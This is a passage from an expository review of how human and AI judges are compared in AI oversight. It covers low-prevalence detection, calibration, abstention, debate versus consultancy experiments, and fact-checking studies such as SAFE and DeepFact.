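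Evans and colleagues admit that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would make the result more striking. But a stricter threshold in the clinic doesn't quite explain the result on its own. The false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, and under the bell-curve model a shift of that size should have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. With only 50 cases of each kind, the rest of the increase in misses could be chance, or the radiologists may really have been worse at finding cancers during an ordinary working day.

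People may miss even more at the low base rates that matter for monitoring AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may come from players not knowing what the rarest items looked like. Anthropic's paid testers also had a rare target, one dangerous command in a session of ordinary requests. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and would probably have refused more if half of the requests had been dangerous.

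### Shifted thresholds and early stopping

People who become stricter when problems are rare aren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone with H's d-prime of 2.5 who wanted to make as few errors as possible would miss 11% of problems at a base rate of 50% and 47% at a base rate of 5%. Real people may instead try to make about as many misses as false alarms, as *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests. With the same d-prime, they would miss 11% of problems at a 50% base rate and 35% at 5%. Either approach is sensible unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening.

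The evidence for a shifted threshold is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d-prime showed no reliable change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

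Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an object a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. Later researchers have disagreed about how much the early stopping matters. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other people a key for reversing their previous answer, and with it they missed 4% of tools at a base rate of 50% and 10% at both lower rates. These people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. However, their average response took less than three seconds, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain missed tumours. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to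 the stricter threshold for calling an object a target, at least in dynamic search.

A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the trials, whether they had been thinking about something else. For trials with a target, the best-fitting statistical model used only mind wandering, not the base rate. It fitted only slightly better than the other models that included mind wandering, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has a direct effect too. They also didn't manipulate mind wandering, so their experiment can't establish how many misses it causes.

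The reason people miss rare problems affects how to compare them with a model. If they only become stricter about what they flag, an evaluator can allow for this by comparing judges at the same false positive rate. If their attention drifts or they stop looking too soon, they are worse at finding rare problems, and a balanced test hides this weakness. A model that reads each item afresh has no obvious reason to share it.

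All of this work used images. Judging whether a chatbot's sentence is misleading is closer to classification, where the shift can go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had earlier left out. In AI oversight, that would mean more false alarms as real problems became rarer. An evaluator therefore has to measure which way people shift on such tasks.

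### What judges should know about the base rate

Participants form a belief about the base rate even if nobody tells them what it is. In a balanced test, they soon notice that problems are common and judge accordingly. Ideally, the test would have the same base rate as the real job, and the evaluator would tell participants what it is. This is fair, but the base rate would still affect their judgments. Fleck and Mitroff told participants before each set of trials whether the target tools would be common or rare, and warned them against answering "absent" automatically. Participants still missed 31% of the tools when they were rare.

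If human judges are told the base rate, the model should be given it in its prompt. Otherwise, people who know that 5% of items contain a problem can choose a suitable threshold and the model can't. Withholding the base rate from everyone can still give people an advantage, because a person who judges 500 items in a row learns something about it, while a model that sees each item in a new session does not. The evaluator should decide whether to include the base rate in the prompt before choosing the model's cut-off.

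The amount of feedback in a test also matters. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, although the interval runs from almost zero to nearly two. People who approve an agent's actions seldom learn about a miss straight away, so a test with feedback after every trial may make them look worse at catching rare problems than they would be at work.

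*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including forced slow responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had more success by scattering known targets with feedback among the ordinary trials. The benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the probe trials, so it may not extend to kinds of problem that nobody planted. The test should include such probes if the real job will. Otherwise, they make the people in the test better at detection than the people who will do the work.

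A test at a realistic base rate can be too long for one sitting. At 1%, a test with 50 problem items needs 5,000 items in total. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding their cases in work the radiologists were already doing, and a company could plant errors in its own review queue in the same way. Evaluators who can't do this may have to use a balanced test, but then the human rates they measure apply to a 50% base rate and shouldn't be used in a forecast for 1%.

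### Calibration and the Brier score

Many judges give a probability as well as a verdict, as people often do when they judge debates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the sentences it rates as 80% likely to be false are false. The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, where lower scores are better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a problem and the outcome, which is 1 for a problem and 0 for a sound item.

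Suppose a judge reads five sentences, one of which is false.

| Sentence | Stated chance that it is false | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 (false) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 (true) | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 (true) | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 (true) | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 (true) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.94 / 5 = 0.188. Half of the sentences marked 0.9 were false, and none of those marked 0.2 were. Grouping the sentences by stated probability in this way splits the score exactly into reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

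- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group: (2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.088. A perfectly calibrated judge has a reliability of 0.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate of 0.2: (2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.060. It is higher when the judge separates problem items from sound ones.
- Uncertainty depends only on the base rate: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160.

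This judge ranks the sentences well, with an AUC of 0.875. Yet always answering 0.2, the base rate, would give a better Brier score, 0.160, because the judge is overconfident. If it had answered 0.5 where it answered 0.9, and 0 where it answered 0.2, its reliability term would be 0 and its Brier score 0.100.

Brier scores from test sets with different base rates aren't directly comparable, because uncertainty changes with the base rate. A judge who always gives the base rate as the probability of a problem scores 0.25 on a balanced test and 0.0475 on one where 5% of items are problems. A model that scores 0.06 on the second test therefore does worse than this baseline, while a person who scores 0.15 on the first does better than it, even though the model's score is lower.

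### Recalibration with labelled cases

A judge can rank cases well and still make poor decisions about them, as a study from October 2026 shows. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 model raters to transcripts of 189 interviews. Each rater combined one of 11 open models with a particular prompt, answer format and scoring rule. The raters estimated each person's score on a standard depression questionnaire, where 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Lin compared these estimates with the questionnaires that the people had filled in themselves, on which 30% screened positive.

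Typical versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 such people, 30 of them positive, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Their accuracies would be about 78% and 48%. The difference comes from how far each model overestimated scores on average, which the AUC doesn't measure. Each extra point of overestimation added about 13 flags per 100 people in the middle of the range. Just reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

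A small number of labelled cases repaired much of this. Lin took 40 people with known questionnaire scores, kept the raters whose AUC on those 40 was at least 0.70, and moved each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the same share of the 40 as had screened positive. On everyone else, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Using 20 or 80 labelled people left disagreement at 22% and 20%, so more labels barely helped. The raters still ranked people differently, and moving a threshold can't change that. (The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, since flagging nobody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

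The choice of correction affected both how many positives the raters caught and how often they disagreed. When Lin set thresholds to keep at least 80% of the labelled positives, the raters caught 78% of positives among the other people, but disagreed about 27% of them. A linear correction reduced disagreement to 16%, but the median rater then caught only 42% of positives. Corrections also didn't always carry over to new interviews. In a second set of 86 interviews, with automatic transcripts, 34% of people were positive. After subtracting each rater's old average error, the median rater flagged only 23%. With the old prevalence-matched thresholds, the median rater flagged 37%, which was closer to the true rate.

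Lin used models with at most 21 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering, so current frontier models may have smaller offsets. No clinicians read the transcripts, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have disagreed less, but it gives an idea of how much an evaluator can change a model's apparent performance with 40 labels.

### Treating both sides alike

Evaluators often fit a model's confidence to labelled data and take people's confidence as they state it. This removes the model's calibration error and leaves the people's in. If a model and a person had both given the answers in the five-sentence example, fitting only the model's would produce scores of 0.100 for the model and 0.188 for the person, although they are equally good judges. (A real evaluator would do the fitting on other items.)

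Comparing the raw confidence of people and models is fair, and shows whose stated confidence an overseer can use without correction. Fitting a correction to both is also fair, and shows whose judgments are more informative once corrected. For the second comparison, both should get the same labelled items. One person seldom answers enough items to support a detailed correction, but an evaluator can fit one curve for the whole group or estimate one number per person for general overconfidence. People can also learn from labelled cases directly, so if a model gets 40 cases to set its threshold, the people should see the same 40 with the answers before the test begins.

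Evaluators can convert even yes-or-no verdicts into calibrated probabilities. At a base rate of 5%, a flag from H means a 46% chance of a problem, and a pass means about 1%. Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, use the same principle to correct labels from crowd workers, contractors or AI judges. They estimate each labeller's TPR and specificity from earlier rounds in which experts checked some of the items, then weight that labeller's new verdicts accordingly. The corrections can be large, since the seven labellers in one of their data sets agreed with the experts on from under 40% to over 80% of items.

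The method treats people and models identically, as a fair comparison requires. But it assumes that a labeller's rates stay the same from one round to the next, even when the task changes. The rare-target experiments are evidence against that assumption for people. If the earlier round had many more problems than the new one, a human labeller's old TPR will probably be too high, and the correction will be wrong in a way it might not be for a model.

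### Abstention and coverage

Some judges may decline to answer when they are unsure. Coverage is the share of items a judge answers. Accuracy on those items usually rises as coverage falls, because the judge has skipped the hard ones.

Imagine 100 items, 70 easy and 30 hard. A person answers all of them and gets 96% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right, or about 87% overall. A model would get 95% and 60%, but it abstains on every hard item, so its reported accuracy is 95%. It looks eight points better than the person although it is worse on both kinds of item. To compare them fairly, the evaluator could equalize coverage by scoring both on the 70 items the model answered, or by letting the person skip their 30 least certain items. The second option requires a confidence rating from the person on every item. If people only have an "unsure" button, the evaluator can instead set the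 model's confidence cut-off so that its coverage matches each person's.

In Lin's data, a single rater judged 75% of people correctly after recalibration. When Lin kept only the 71% of people on whom at least four fifths of the raters agreed, the majority vote was correct 86% of the time. But single raters were correct on 83% of those people, so eight of the 11 points of improvement came from dropping the difficult cases. A single rater that skipped its own closest calls, and also judged 71% of people, was correct 82% of the time.

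Abstention also changed the base rate. Only 23% of the people kept were positive for depression, compared with 30% before, so flagging nobody would have been right 77% of the time. Dropping the difficult cases raised the majority vote's accuracy from 78% to 86%, but the share of positives it caught went from 58% to 56%. An evaluator who lets judges abstain should therefore report coverage separately for problem items and sound ones.

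Coverage also depends on the unit being counted. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, had models label the stated purposes of grants to American universities and accepted their labels only above a confidence cut-off. With a target of at most 5% error by value, the rule accepted labels covering 80% of the money outside the human sample, while a comparable rule that counted texts instead of dollars accepted none. If an overseer cares about a few very serious failures, a coverage figure that counts every item equally may be a poor measure of the remaining risk.

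A reviewer still has to handle the items that a judge skips. In Lin's example, the skipped cases included 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive, and the majority vote found only about 13 of the other 24. Most of the people it hadn't found were therefore left for a reviewer, but Lin did not measure how well a reviewer would do or what the review would cost.

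## Debate experiments with human and model judges

In debate, a method of AI oversight, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The idea is that a judge who can't check an answer alone may still be able to judge an argument about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

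People and models can both judge debates, but their scores are not easy to compare. A judge's score depends on how well the judge used the arguments, how good the arguments were, and how much the judge could have guessed without them.

### Debate and consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has this structure, because a person usually must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But ordinary assistants don't argue for a wrong answer half the time, so consultancy is closer to a worst case.

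Both procedures need a judge who knows less than the models that are arguing. The simplest way to arrange this is to ask a question about a story that only the debaters can read.

### The 2024 comparison

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the main comparison of human and model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They kept the questions that everyone with unlimited reading time had answered correctly but that fewer than half of the people given 45 seconds had answered correctly. For each question, the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

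A debate had three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. A consultant could write up to 300 words a round, so both kinds of transcript had a limit of 900 words. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges were told to trust only those. Consultants argued for the right answer about half the time, so the judge's prior was 50/50 in both procedures.

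GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. The human judges were 21 paid workers who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The strongest model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
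| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human lead | 12 points | 24 points | 12 points | |

People did better than the model in all three procedures. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models of the time were limited as automated overseers.

### Raw accuracy against uplift

Human judges were 12 points more accurate than the model in debate, but they were also 12 points more accurate with no help, so their lead in debate isn't evidence that they judge debates better. People could guess the answer from the question alone 60% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (50%). Uplift is the accuracy a judge gains from a procedure over that judge's own accuracy without it. Debate gave both kinds of judge an uplift of 28 points. Consultancy gave people 18 points and the model only 6.

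Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the gap between no help and full access to the story their model judges closed:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with the procedure − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help).

For the model in debate, this share is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 63%. For people, it is (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97%, if people who have read the story get 89% right. The 89% comes from the original QuALITY annotators, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do better on their own questions, which they had filtered more strictly. If people who have read the story got every question right, the share for people would fall to 70%.

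| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift from consultancy | 18 points | 6 points |
| Uplift from debate | 28 points | 28 points |
| Share of gap closed by consultancy | 45% to 62% | 13% |
| Share of gap closed by debate | 70% to 97% | 63% |

Uplift and the share of the gap closed disagree about debate because the model had more room to improve. It started 44.5 points below its ceiling, and people started between 29 and 40 points below theirs, so the same 28-point gain closed a larger share of the human gap. Uplift is how many more answers out of 100 a judge will get right, while the share is how close debate comes to replacing reading the story. Neither measures skill alone, since people's gain from 60% to 88% may well be harder than the model's from 48% to 76%. In a choice between two answers, an unbiased judge's accuracy is Φ(d-prime / √2), so people's d-prime rose by about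 1.3 and the model's by about 1.1. By this measure people gained slightly more, but the difference is much smaller than the shares suggest.

The tie at 28 points also depends on a weak estimate of people's no-help accuracy, which Khan and colleagues measured in a later experiment with 24 other questions. If 90% of people could guess the answers to three of those questions, instead of 50%, that alone would have raised the score by 5 points. Michael and colleagues used similar questions and asked judges for a probability before the debate began. In 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, which suggests that people had little basis for choosing an answer (although someone who is only 52% sure can still be right 60% of the time). If people's true no-help accuracy on the 47 questions was 50%, their uplift from debate was 38 points, ten more than the model's. The share of the gap that debate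 closed would hardly change, at 97% with a ceiling of 89%.

The model's scores are uncertain too. With 47 questions, chance could easily move its debate accuracy by 10 points in either direction, although it also closed about 60% of the gap on a larger set of 400 questions. Its ceiling may be too low, because the model was told only to answer when it had the full story, but to reason step by step first when it judged debates. A higher ceiling would mean the model closed a smaller share of the gap.

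The 2024 results show that people judged these debates more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo did, but they are much weaker evidence that people made better use of the arguments. That evidence is stronger for consultancy, where people gained three times as much as the model did, although the consultants may have given the model a harder task than they gave people.

### What else differed between people and the model

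A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts it rated most persuasive, and GPT-4-Turbo was also the model judge. The consultants' arguments were therefore selected to persuade the model judge rather than the human judges. In tests with the model judge, selecting from more drafts made consultants arguing for the wrong answer relatively more persuasive and lowered accuracy. In debate, it raised accuracy because it helped the debater with the correct answer more. Using the same model to select drafts and to judge may therefore have lowered the model judge's accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate.

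Some evidence suggests that different things persuade people and models. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with human judges. Based on their ratings with model judges, one should have beaten the other in about 69% of debates, but human judges were nearly equally accurate with either debater.

The 88% accuracy also came from people who had been selected and had practised. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers and trained them for a week on 24 easier questions, showing them the correct answer each time. They then dropped nine workers who disagreed too often with the others or wrote poor explanations. They deliberately did not select on accuracy, but found afterwards that ranking by accuracy would have given much the same order. The remaining 21 gave an average of over 100 verdicts each in experiments before the main test.

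GPT-4-Turbo had no solved examples in its prompt. When Khan and colleagues added up to four, its accuracy rose by about 6 points, which would halve the human lead in debate. Taking the majority of three verdicts instead of one added about 4 points. The two gains may not be additive, and the solved examples were closer to the test questions than the human judges' training questions were. The model's instructions had also already gone through several versions, and with the early ones it accepted invented quotations as readily as verified ones.

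Pooling helped people even more. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But the software had generated a new debate for every person, so pooling six people's verdicts also pooled six debates. Khan and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the human gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out weak arguments. The model's three votes seem to have come from three readings of one debate.

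The order of the answers mattered less. Model judges often favour whichever answer is in a certain position, so Khan and colleagues had the model judge every debate twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the two scores. Human judges saw each debate once, with the answers in random order. This should be fair on average, since averaging evens out the effect of a lucky or unlucky order on the model's score but doesn't correct its verdicts.

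### Confidence

In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges gave a confidence with each verdict, and their more confident verdicts were more accurate. Keeping only the debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the rest, despite being less sure.

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that the human judges had read, and took the probability it assigned to each answer as its confidence. The model was overconfident in both debate and consultancy. It was sometimes still more than 98% sure when swapping the answers had reversed its verdict. Dropping its least confident verdicts left debate ahead of consultancy at every level of coverage, but the paper shows this only as curves and gives no figure to compare with the human 65% and 94%.

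Even this comparison favoured the human judges, who had spent an hour or two on a calibration course and had to explain each verdict in writing. The model's probabilities came from a prompt that allowed it to answer only A or B, with no written reasoning, and they were not corrected for overconfidence.

### Experiments with one kind of judge

Michael and colleagues used only human judges but varied whether people or GPT-4 argued. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team and took turns as debaters and judges. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

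The reversal seems to come from GPT-4 being unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A score for "human judges in consultancy" therefore depends as much on the consultant as on the judges. It also depends on which judges took part. In debates between people, each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. No model judged these transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have been easier or harder to fool.

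Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only model judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate beat consultancy on every task they tried. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat having the judge answer without help. They tested a much wider range of tasks than the two reading studies, including mathematics, coding and logic, but their results can't show whether human judges would have gained as much on those tasks, or whether debate would still have beaten consultancy.

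The gains were smaller on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had similarly found that debates between copies of GPT-4 mostly failed to help GPT-4 as the judge on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and didn't help the weaker Claude 2 either. Much of the 28-point gain on the reading questions probably came from seeing the right quotations. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show how well either kind of judge would follow a difficult argument about evidence they can already see.

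### Judges with prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject that people have strong opinions about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They used 121 claims about Covid-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. As judges, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued the claims, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each debate.

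| Human judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4% to 55.9% | 64.2% to 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% to 64.3% | 62.0% to 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |

Asking each person for a verdict beforehand provides a baseline on the same claim, which measures uplift better than a baseline from 24 other questions. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both groups. Consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate, mostly because consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of the correct one.

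The debate and consultancy groups weren't equivalent, however. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The two groups had similar accuracy at the start, so the selection didn't favour people who knew more about Covid, but it may have favoured people who are good at using arguments.

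Model judges then assessed the same claims in new sessions. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as the human judges (70.1%). When prompted with the background and Covid beliefs of a human participant, it was right 78.5% of the time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models with personas can oversee other models more reliably than the people they imitate.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The debaters in the 78.5% condition also knew the judge's persona, but accuracy was still 77.3% when they didn't. Nearly all of the gain over plain GPT-4o therefore seems to come from the judge's prompt, and that gain is larger than the whole uplift people got from debate. It is unclear why posing as a member of the public, half of the time a sceptical one, should make a model more accurate about Covid. The comparison also gives only the models' final accuracy.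 GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers, in which case 78.5% could reflect very little uplift. The 448 sessions also covered only 121 claims, so the difference is probably less certain than if each session had used a different claim.

Plain GPT-4o and the human judges were equally accurate, but they agreed in only 67.9% of debate sessions. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time, so the model and the humans shared some of their mistakes, but far from all.

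Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with claims about climate change, using only model judges. Debate again made the judges harder to mislead than consultancy did, although the order of the speakers affected GPT-4o. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so raw accuracies on them aren't comparable with those on the Covid claims.

### Agreement with people as the score

A model can also be a good judge of debating in the sense that its ratings of speeches match people's. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches on topics such as genetic engineering. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side. Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, and one, Qwen-72B, agreed slightly better.

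The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower marks. The difference was largest for speeches written by older software. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5 on average, nearly two points below the human ratings. The models again differed from people more in threshold than in ranking, which affects the two measures of agreement differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B because its marks were spread more like the human ones, but it was worse at ranking the speeches.

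The raters assessed how good a speech was, not whether its claims were correct, so these results don't measure whether a judge can find the truth. Five of the strongest model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No person rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would agree.

### Newer model judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used more recent models and hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and the proposer defended its own answer instead of an assigned one. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant who must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

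The experiments covered five pairs of models, with judges scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It also helped one pair of Qwen models but made no difference to the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added no further gain.

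Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two of five judge-critic pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest looking at both a judge's final score and whether the judge checks the arguments.

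The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. For the Qwen pair that benefited, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because it raised the judge's score without the critic but hardly changed its score in debate. A careless prompt can therefore create apparent uplift if used for the baseline, or hide uplift if used for the final judgment.

No people took part in this experiment, and newer models have since overtaken both Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5. None of the studies described here has people and current frontier models judging the same transcripts. Khan and colleagues came closest, with GPT-4-Turbo and the confidence test, so the 12-point human lead was measured against a model from 2023. Michael and colleagues warned that the stories are in the public domain and that a model judge might remember them from its training. GPT-4-Turbo's 48% without help was reassuring,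 but repeating the comparison would also require new no-help scores, because a newer model could score well above that without reading the debate.

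## Fact-checking studies with crowd workers, experts and models

In the debate experiments, anyone could settle a question by reading the story. Most factual claims can't be settled by reading a single text, so their gold labels come from people who looked for evidence and reached a verdict. A comparison of models with people therefore depends on both who judged the claims in the study and who produced the gold labels.

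### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

A well-known claim that a model beats human fact-checkers comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, March 2024), a Google DeepMind paper. The paper introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for evidence on each one, and decide whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had also rated, SAFE agreed with the workers 72% of the time. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the workers.

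These numbers are enough to estimate SAFE's lead in accuracy over the workers, but not the accuracy of either. Where SAFE and the workers gave the same rating, they were both right or both wrong, so the lead comes from the other 28% of facts. If the workers were right in the 24 sampled disagreements where SAFE was wrong, SAFE's lead is 28% × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 15 points. If neither was right in those 24 (SAFE can also rate a fact "irrelevant"), the lead is 28% × 0.76, or about 21 points. With only 100 sampled cases, the true share of disagreements in which SAFE is right could plausibly be from 67% to 84%, which widens the range for the lead to 10 to 24 points.

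SAFE clearly outperformed these crowd workers, assuming that the verdicts on the 100 cases were sound. But its own accuracy is still largely unknown, because it also depends on how many of the ratings it shared with the workers were right. SAFE was right on about 93% of facts if all the shared ratings were right, and on about 79% if a fifth of them were wrong. Its lead over the workers would be the same in both cases.

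The first version of the abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models* said that models can achieve "superhuman rating performance". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected, as VentureBeat reported, that "superhuman" here seemed to mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not a real fact-checker. He compared this to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. The objection is right, because no professional fact-checkers took part in the comparison. When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, the numbers were the same, but the abstract instead said that models can "outperform crowdsourced human annotators".

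### Experts and hidden test claims

Experts can also do badly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check "deep research reports", long literature reviews that an AI system writes after searching the web. Each student proposed six research questions in areas where they had published. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports from five fields, so there seem to have been only five students. The students labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

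The researchers had hidden 143 test claims among these sentences. Of these, 120 were sentences from the report in which they had planted an error. For example, they swapped the papers credited with two findings, and they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. The other 23 were true claims with a citation and a narrow scope. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour. They judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%).

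The students' score of 60.8% is hard to interpret on its own. They chose from three labels, but the test claims were labeled only as supported or unsupported. Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported" when they scored models, and presumably did the same for the students. If so, a student who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

Very different checkers could also have scored 61%. The table gives two invented examples and the accuracy each would have on ordinary claims from these reports, where 27% of claims were unsupported.

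| | Planted errors caught | True claims passed | Score on the hidden claims | Accuracy on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient checker | 65 of 120 | 22 of 23 | 61% | 84% |
| Erratic checker | 74 of 120 | 13 of 23 | 61% | 58% |
| "Unsupported" every time | 120 of 120 | 0 of 23 | 84% | 27% |

The 60.8% therefore can't be read as the share of an ordinary report that an expert would judge correctly, for the reasons given in "Base rates and confidence", but it does limit how many errors the students could have caught. They caught at least 64 of the 120 planted errors, if they passed all 23 true claims, and at most 87. So they missed between 27% and 47% of the errors planted in reports on their own specialities, even though they knew they were being tested, which is the more worrying result for oversight.

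Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than those AI systems make on their own. Huang and colleagues modelled theirs on failures they had seen in a pilot study. When they later showed the students how they had built the test claims, the students confirmed 99.3% of the answers, so bad test claims don't explain the low score.

### From 60.8% to 90.9%

The same students later reached 90.9% by reviewing objections from models. Huang and colleagues call the procedure "audit-then-score". A model checks each claim, and if it disagrees with the current label, it must submit a verdict and the evidence for it. An auditor compares this with the reasons behind the current label and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the updated labels.

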